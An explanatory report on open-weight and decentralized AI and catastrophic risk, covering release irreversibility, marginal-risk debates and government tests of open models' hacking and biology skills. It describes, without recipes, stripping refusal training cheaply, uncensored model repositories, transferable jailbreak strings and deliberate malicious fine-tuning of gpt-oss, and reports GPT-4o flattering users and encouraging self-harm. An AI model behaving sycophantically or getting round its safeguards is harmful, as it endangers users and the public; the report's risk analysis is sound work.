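# Open-source and decentralized AI: catastrophic risk, and who is responsible when no one controls the system

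## What are open-weight, open-source and decentralized AI?

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and let the public use the models only as a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With open-source AI, in the strict sense, the developer also publishes the code and enough information about the training data for other people to study the model and build something equivalent. Decentralized AI is defined instead by who builds the model. Many parties contribute computers over the internet and train it together, with little or no central coordination.

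A model can end up outside any single organization's control because its developer published it or because many parties built it together. People who study catastrophic risk care about this because an organization in control can watch for misuse, fix a fault or switch the system off. Supporters of openness often do not want a handful of companies to hold those powers.

### Weights, and what people do to them

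Training works by repeated small corrections. Engineers write code that defines the model's structure, then run it on an enormous body of text or images. The model produces a guess, a program measures how wrong it was, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After a very large number of rounds, the billions or even trillions of weights hold whatever the model can do. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) compares the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to its furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so developers can't simply read them from the file. They find out what a model can do mostly by testing it.

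Changing a finished model usually costs far less than making one. Fine-tuning means training the existing weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Such refusals are one kind of safeguard, which is any measure that aims to prevent harmful use, whether it is built into the weights or applied around them (monitoring users, banning accounts). But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model too. This can make it safer or less safe, depending on who does it and why, according to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), a paper for the non-profit Partnership on AI.

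The changed model is a derivative of the old one. Meditron, for instance, is a medical version of Meta's Llama. Merging, which blends the weights of two or more related models, also produces derivatives. Both hobbyists and large companies make them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, is a further-trained version of the Chinese company Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K3, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, so a popular base model ends up with many descendants, and its developer has no way to know about all of them.

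### What a release hands over

A closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on the developer's computers, and users receive only its answers. They send requests through a chat page or an interface for other software. The developer can record a request, refuse it, ban the user, or quickly replace the model.

In a gated download, the developer hands over the file, but only to applicants who give their details or accept certain terms. The developer can control who gets the first copies this way, but not what those people do next, including whether they pass the file to someone else.

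Anyone can download open weights, though the licence often sets conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate a separate licence, and a further policy lists forbidden uses. The model still runs for someone who breaks these conditions. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek attached almost no conditions to its R1 model, whose licence lets anyone use it commercially, change it, and use its output to train other models.

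Full open source has a formal definition. The Open Source Initiative (2024), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on October 28, 2024. It requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms meaningful, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

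That last item is a compromise. A developer must share whatever training data it legally can, but need only describe the rest. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that privacy and copyright law often let a developer train on data it may not share, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Some people in the open-source community think the requirement is too weak, since nobody can fully reproduce a model without the data.

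Even so, few famous models meet the standard. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, all of them better known to researchers than to the public. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, for missing components, unsuitable licences or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. (The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results were part of drafting the definition, and certify nothing.)

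Many developers use the term "open source" anyway, which critics call openwashing. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the confusion to people using "open" for two separate properties, and a developer can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is completeness, meaning how much of the code, data and documentation the developer has published. The second is openness itself, meaning how freely the licence lets people use what has been published.

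Most of these distinctions matter less for catastrophic risk than for arguments about software freedom. Someone who wants to fine-tune the refusals out of a model needs its weights but not its training data. The data and training code matter more to people who want to audit or rebuild a model. The most important distinction for risk is therefore whether a model's weights are publicly available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but that nobody can close it again afterwards.

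### One builder who lets go, or many who never held on

People often confuse two ways a model can end up with no one controlling it, and the difference matters a good deal for blame. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro and at first offered it only as a service, so it had as much control over the model as any closed developer has. It then chose to publish the weights, on a known date, when it could have tested for longer, waited, or kept them private. In a decentralized project there may never be such a decision, because each contributor supplies a part and none of them ever had full control to give up.

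*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) classifies training runs by how many parties supply the computers and how many sites they are located at.

| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

Distributed training spreads the computation across several sites without changing who controls it. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, for example, and ran all of the training itself. Developers split up training largely because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. The biggest training runs in 2025 already drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households.

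For INTELLECT-1, the start-up Prime Intellect had contributors on different continents train a model of about ten billion weights together over ordinary internet connections. The model was small next to the leading models of its day, and somewhat weak for its size. But the people behind such projects hope to gather enough volunteered computing power to train collectively owned, open-source models that rival the industry's best. A project that succeeded would lack both kinds of control, because no single party would have built the model and anyone could copy its weights.

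The vocabulary causes trouble here. Engineers used to call training "distributed" whenever it used more than one chip, which by now covers every large model, and many writers still treat "distributed" and "decentralized" as synonyms. Kryś and colleagues want to reserve "decentralized" for training without a central coordinator. By that strict test nobody had quite achieved it when they wrote in July 2025. Most networks kept either a central server that combined everyone's results or an organization that assigned the work, so "decentralized" is best read as a matter of degree. (How far the training methods can go is a technical question of its own.)

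Many people can build a model together without the project being decentralized in this sense. White and colleagues describe grassroots collaborations such as BigScience, which made BLOOM, and EleutherAI, which made GPT-Neo. Projects like these pool people's work, which they can do on machines that belong to a single owner.

### Who stands between a model and its effects

However a model was made, it usually passes through several parties before it affects anyone. This series of parties is usually called the value chain, and five roles in it matter most here. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro on medical notes and uploads the result to Hugging Face, a site where people store and download models. A second firm builds the new version into an app for clinics, and a doctor asks the app about a patient's dose. Moonshot, which developed Kimi, is the base developer. The first firm is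 the adapter, Hugging Face is the host, the second firm is the deployer, and the doctor is the user. The patient has the most to lose but has none of the five roles in this example.

Srikumar and colleagues based their version of the chain on a workshop in April 2024. It includes more parties, among them chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers and app stores. They also warn against taking the word "chain" too literally. Steps can happen in parallel, repeat or be skipped, as when someone downloads a base model and uses it at home with no adapter or deployer in between. One party can also hold several roles. A host that runs models for customers as well as storing them can monitor use much as a deployer can.

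With a closed model, one company often fills every role except the user's, so it is clear whom to contact when something goes wrong, although outsiders see less of what happened. With an open model, the same duties are spread among parties who may not know of one another. Srikumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that responsibilities then tend to be neglected.

### What counts as a catastrophe

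In this report, "catastrophic" harm means mass casualties (for example, from an engineered disease), crippled infrastructure (such as a long failure of power or water supplies after a cyberattack), or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. People already use open models for fraud, disinformation and fake sexual images of real people, which are serious harms but on a smaller scale.

Tse and colleagues have much the same "red lines", or outcomes they regard as unacceptable: offensive hacking, biological threats and loss of control, plus large-scale manipulation. But they leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that it is more likely with open weights than with closed ones. Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models, which is a reason to check that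 judgement but not to dismiss it.

### The open models of late 2026

Chinese laboratories release most of the strongest open models. When Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, it overtook rivals including models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on one widely used index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, under a licence it wrote itself. Z.AI's GLM 5.3 is another strong Chinese model. The leading American open model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on December 1. France's Mistral and the American chip maker Nvidia also publish open weights.

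Anyone may download K3.1 Pro, but few can run it at home. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes in a compressed form that stores each number less precisely. 问舟 (2026) notes in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, written for the Chinese technology site IT Home, that even the compressed form is practically impossible to run on a single computer with a consumer graphics card.

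*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had come out. Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Most earlier flagships also trailed by roughly two to six months, including Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days).

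Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research organization Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Amazon's own figures also show open models doing relatively worse on private tests. On a public coding test called DeepSWE, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon chose those tasks, and Ergo did best on them among the open models, so that ranking of open models is somewhat suspect. But Ergo scored only 20.5, and Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap between open and closed models.

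So three months probably understates how far open models lag, and an average across many skills can hide a different lag in any one of them, including hacking. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If so, open models are further behind the best existing models than a comparison with those on sale would show.

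## Why might releasing a model's weights add to catastrophic risk?

Publishing a model's weights does not make the model any more capable. It changes who can use the model, and what the developer can do once somebody misuses it. The main worry is that an open model could help a group spread a pathogen or cripple a power grid, where a closed model would have refused or its developer would have noticed and cut the group off. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made this case early, and later writers have mostly refined it. The argument has five steps, and any of them can fail. (Whether anyone could stop a model that escaped human control is a separate question.)

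### Nobody can take back a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. If that model turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people download gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and that nobody can reliably stop them from using or sharing their copies.

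Hosts can delete their copies of the weights. This deters many casual wrongdoers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and people who want the dangerous behaviour have a reason to keep the original.

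The decision to release a model's weights could easily be wrong, which makes it more serious that the release can't be undone. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

The contrast with closed models disappears if their weights also get out. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later they had spread across the internet. Unlike a fully closed model, though, LLaMA was a gated download, and many people had the file. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a fully closed model's weights, so the contrast holds for now, but it depends on how well a few companies secure their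 computers.

### Monitoring and bans stop working

People can run an open model on their own machines, on rented general-purpose computers, or through a company that hosts models for customers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that in all three cases, the developer can't see how the model is used by default. The developer can't spot a suspicious pattern of requests or ban the person making them. Some developers ship filtering software with the weights, but users can switch it off. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its filter by deleting one line of code.

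This step is weaker for very large models. Most users of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, must rent a machine or go through a host, and a host knows which models it is running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with hosts. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still apply controls at the right chokepoints after a developer has lost control of the weights.

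Losing the ability to monitor how a model is used also matters only as much as the monitoring worked. A request for a closed model to find security flaws in a program looks the same whether the person sending it is planning an attack or has the job of fixing the flaws.

### Anyone can remove the refusals

Trained refusals stay in the weights after release, but they come out cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 worth of computing. (Some newer safeguards are harder to remove; how much harder is a question for later.)

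Removing refusals only gives access to abilities the model already has, so this step in the argument fails if the model never learned the dangerous material. Teaching it a new dangerous skill takes a suitable set of examples, more computing and more expertise, as Seger and colleagues acknowledge. The step also wouldn't count against openness in particular if closed models' protections were just as easy to remove. Researchers have removed the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer offered customers. However, the developer could monitor that service or shut it down, which isn't possible once the weights are public.

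### One skilled group can do it for everyone

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers.

| Tier | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software, and try published tricks for getting around its refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build it into larger automated systems |
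| Well-resourced actors | Match the original developer's expertise, data, money and computing power |

Most people belong to the first tier, but Tse and colleagues think they could still use a model without its safeguards. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

People already remove safeguards from open-weight models on a large scale. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 repositories (project pages) on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed versions, which are easier to run on modest hardware. Another 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used or recommended an uncensored model. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found that Hugging Face had flagged only about a sixth of the uncensored models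 the study identified there.

These counts show how easily stripped models spread, but not how dangerous they are. Many repositories hold the same weights in different formats, and removing refusals doesn't make a weak model more capable. A stripped copy of a very large model also needs the same expensive hardware as the original. Republishing is therefore most worrying for models capable enough to help with an attack but small enough for many people to run. An attacker who downloads one still has to find the laboratory, the materials or the way into a network.

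### Flaws spread to derivatives

The last step concerns accidents as much as misuse. When developers adapt the same base model, their products can inherit the same weaknesses, such as susceptibility to trick prompts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but one that releases them depends on each downstream developer to adopt the fix. People often neglect updates to ordinary software, even though these usually make it work better. Seger and colleagues expect them to neglect AI safety updates more, because these often take away something the user could do before. Downstream developers can also add flaws by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely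 to refuse harmful requests.

Attacks developed on open models can also work on closed ones. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same attack worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Closed models spread flaws too, and a popular one may underlie more products than any open model does, but its developer can repair those flaws more easily. This difference shrinks if those who adapt open models update promptly, or if their changes make the derivatives varied enough that they don't all fail in the same way. Of the five steps, this one seems the least likely to lead to mass casualties, since a shared flaw would be catastrophic only if many critical systems relied on the same model.

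### Why an open model might face a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues use similar reasoning to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, based on four dimensions. The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what oversight. The threat source is whatever could set off the harm, including people in all four tiers, accidents, and faults in the model itself. Enabling capability is what the model can do that a harmful plan would need, especially anything the plan would fail without. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It is higher, for example, where companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

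A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together outpace the fourth. Suppose a closed model and an open one are equally good at planning cyberattacks. The closed model's developer can screen requests and ban customers, which keeps some would-be attackers from using it. The open model is available to all four tiers at once, in settings that range from a supervised hospital system to a private computer with no oversight. Its developer must also consider how capable a well-resourced group could make it by fine-tuning, not only what it can do at release. The open model is therefore more dangerous on the first three dimensions and crosses the threshold at a lower level of capability.

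Releasing a model's weights could also reduce risk by improving resilience, because defenders get the model too. Tse and colleagues accept this and say the threshold might rise over time if defenders use the model well. They also admit that the contrast between open and closed models is less clear in practice, since people misuse closed models as well.

Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization. Z.AI publishes open-weight models and has little to gain from saying that such models need a stricter standard, so its agreement is more persuasive than a closed competitor's would be. But the framework replaces fixed tests with an overall judgement and gives no number for how much lower the threshold should be, so a developer could accept all of it and still release almost anything.

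The judgement also depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. Zhang finds that developers often leave this vague when they test a model before release, and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time. A model that gives little help to an untrained person working alone may still be of much more help to a funded team with a year to spare.

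### The challenge: how much does a release add?

Someone could accept all five steps and still doubt that open models make catastrophe much more likely. People can read about pathogens on the internet, and hackers had automated tools for finding software flaws long before there were chatbots. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the quantity to estimate is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. They lay out six steps for a complete analysis, which are easiest to see with an everyday threat, scam emails tailored to their victims:

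1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is criminals with little skill who let a model write the emails.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Such scams already succeed, so how much damage do they do?
3. Describe the existing defences, such as email filters and the protections built into operating systems.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences. Well-written emails add little if the filters catch them anyway.
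5. Consider how easily defences could adapt, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance that writing the emails was ever the expensive part.

For the fourth step, the analyst has to choose a baseline, which can be web search or a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found all of them incomplete except the one on computer-generated child sexual abuse material. The study of biological weapons described the threat clearly but did not compare the model's help with what anyone could find online. In discussing cyberattacks, Seger and colleagues did not say how common malware attacks already were, offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any, and did not examine their main assumptions. An incomplete study may still be right, as Kapoor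 and colleagues stress, but it can't show by itself that openness has added to the risk.

Several authors worked for organizations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. Still, the method does not always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues applied it and judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

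The verdict on software flaws dates from early 2024 and is no longer reliable. It depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools, and on improving models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. In a joint statement of research priorities written after a conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reported in July 2026 that new AI models had abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defenders can use such discoveries too, so this doesn't prove that attackers have gained the advantage.

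The two camps disagree most about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added risk before anyone concludes that openness is dangerous. In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency similarly concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Seger and colleagues put more emphasis on the permanence of a release, and want developers to hold back a highly capable model until they have rigorously assessed its risks. The marginal risk framework can't settle this disagreement because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it neither weighs risks against benefits nor covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

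### How the warnings of 2023 have held up

In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation could be. They have proved right about the mechanics of release, since developers can't recall their models and thousands of uncensored copies circulate. According to Bengio and colleagues, powerful open models have played a part in many cases of misuse, and some AI models now outscore PhD-level experts on tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons.

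Their expectation that computing power would be a weak barrier looks half right. They based this on the largest Llama 2 model, which took up only about 129 gigabytes and ran on two rented chips for around $4 an hour. Even the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than ten times that size, so the best open models have become harder to run. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Seger and colleagues noted that the estimated cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from at least $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 in 2022.

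No such catastrophe has happened yet. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. More recently, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated such an attack as a future event. Three years without a catastrophe are evidence against the view that one was nearly certain, but very weak evidence against a small yearly risk. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, three years would pass without one about 97% of the time.

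### The baseline moves

The marginal approach is also weakest when the risks are small. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to test how dangerous it could become, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects that this standard is a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Each released model adds to what people can already do, which is the baseline the next developer uses to judge its own model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the resulting gradual rise in risk to slowly heating water that a frog fails to notice.

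Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic attack starts at 1% a year and each new release raises it by 5% of its current level. After *n* releases, the yearly chance is 1% × 1.05ⁿ.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance of attack | Added by the latest release (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – |
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.10% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.28% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.63% | 0.08 |

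Each release adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, so every developer could honestly call its own contribution negligible. Together, though, the releases raise the yearly chance of an attack by 63%, from 1% to 1.63%. If it stayed at that level, the chance of at least one attack in the following decade would be about 15%, compared with under 10% at the original level.

Which models a rule would block depends on the baseline. Suppose regulators blocked any model that raised the risk by more than 10%. If they compared each model with the one before, all ten would pass. If they compared each model with the original risk of 1%, the second release would fail, because two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%.

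Nobody has measured the real figures, and the risk need not climb like this, because defences can improve between releases. If better DNA screening and faster software repairs cut the risk by 5% each time, they would cancel the increases almost exactly, and after ten releases the yearly chance would be slightly below 1%. The example also leaves out closed models and other technology, which change the risk too, so comparing against a fixed baseline would attribute to open releases dangers that they did not create.

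The moving baseline may be the accurate one for a single developer. If DeepSeek was going to publish a similar model within weeks anyway, OpenAI could have prevented only a few weeks of added risk by withholding gpt-oss. But the increases in risk add up across developers, so limiting the total would require a rule that applies to all of them. Tse and colleagues ask each developer to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release, but one developer's review does not bind the others.

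## What have tests and real incidents shown?

Hacking is the easiest to test of the dangerous things an open model might help with, because a program either breaks into a system or doesn't. Nobody can ethically check whether a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon, so researchers rely on substitutes such as exam questions about laboratory work. Real attacks would be better evidence than any test, but few people can observe them.

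### Open models trail closed ones at hacking by months

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two leading open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI identified closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

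The main evidence comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking badly designed encryption or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest 18 suit someone like a data analyst, who knows computers but not security. The hardest eight usually take an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

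AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. On this test, V4-Pro was therefore further behind than the headline lag of four to seven months.

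In the institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed. But AISI attaches several caveats:

- The network result is weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it comes from fewer tests. A model that gets stuck may lack hacking skill, or may just lose track of a long job.
- The simulated networks have no defenders, and a model pays no penalty for setting off alarms.
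- The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.
- In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute has recorded. The results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone who ran the weights on their own machines would pay a different amount. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 full-length runs with V4-Pro for the price of one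 with Opus. The extra attempts would help if the model failed by chance, but not if it was incapable of a necessary step.

### A short lag can still be a wide gap

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Part of the test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. It earns partial credit for partial progress, and reaches the highest level if it can run any code on the victim's machine.

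*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. The figures below come from that assessment, except the American ExploitBench average and GLM-5.2's lack of full exploits, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
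|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. TechInformed points out that one success under these conditions doesn't show how reliably the model could attack real companies.

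Open models could be only four to seven months behind and still score less than half as much, because a few months can make a large difference when closed models improve quickly. AISI measured how long ago closed models were as good as open models are now, while the joint test measured how far ahead the best closed models had since moved. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports both kinds of result for the same model. It puts GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, from February, but on ExploitBench GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

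A lag in months can also be measured only after open models catch up. Open models took four months to match the closed models of February 2026, but nobody can measure the lag behind April's closed models until an open model matches them.

How GLM-5.2 compares with leading American models also depends on the task. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it about as good as those models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. It seems to have fallen behind at turning a flaw into a working attack.

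For an attacker, the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is narrower than the table suggests, because the testers turned off the American models' usual filters to measure their full capability. The public gets these models with the filters on. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without any modification.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at exploits because Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such answers would contain little about exploits. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distillation. But the scores are weak evidence for the accusation, because they would look much the same if exploits were harder to learn than ordinary programming.

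### Later tests show the gap closing further

The security company Irregular later tested a copy of Kimi K3 on machines it controlled. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open model the company had seen solve any part of CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on this benchmark, and closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026. On a harder set of tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made some progress but solved none.

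On August 14, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to hack by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models that Z.AI tested. Three weeks after the joint test found a wide gap in exploit writing, targeted practice had brought another Chinese company's model much closer to the leading ones.

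Z.AI withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, then released them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. Many more attackers could therefore run it than could run Kimi K3.

### OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained private copies of the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. This is the most thorough public test of how harmful an open model could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who report it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

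They first rewarded the model for going along with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and it lost little general ability. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions, including some that asked it to find mistakes another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles like those used in security competitions.

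OpenAI's main threshold was a level it calls "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The study used OpenAI's closed model o3 for comparison because the company had judged it to be below that level.

The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

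Training models for hacking barely helped. Without hints, every model, including o3, failed on all five simulated networks. Most failures happened because the models managed their time badly, misused their tools or gave up on promising ideas, which had little to do with security.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its methods. One of them, the AI evaluation organization METR (2025), reviewed how OpenAI had tested the model but not whether OpenAI should release it.

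Wallace and colleagues give reasons why their estimate of how much gpt-oss added could be too high or too low. They retrained only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get out of rival models and therefore overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was small and patchy, and a real attacker might have found better material. The retrained gpt-oss also looks only slightly below OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology. On the outside tests it matched o3, the model just below that threshold, and OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

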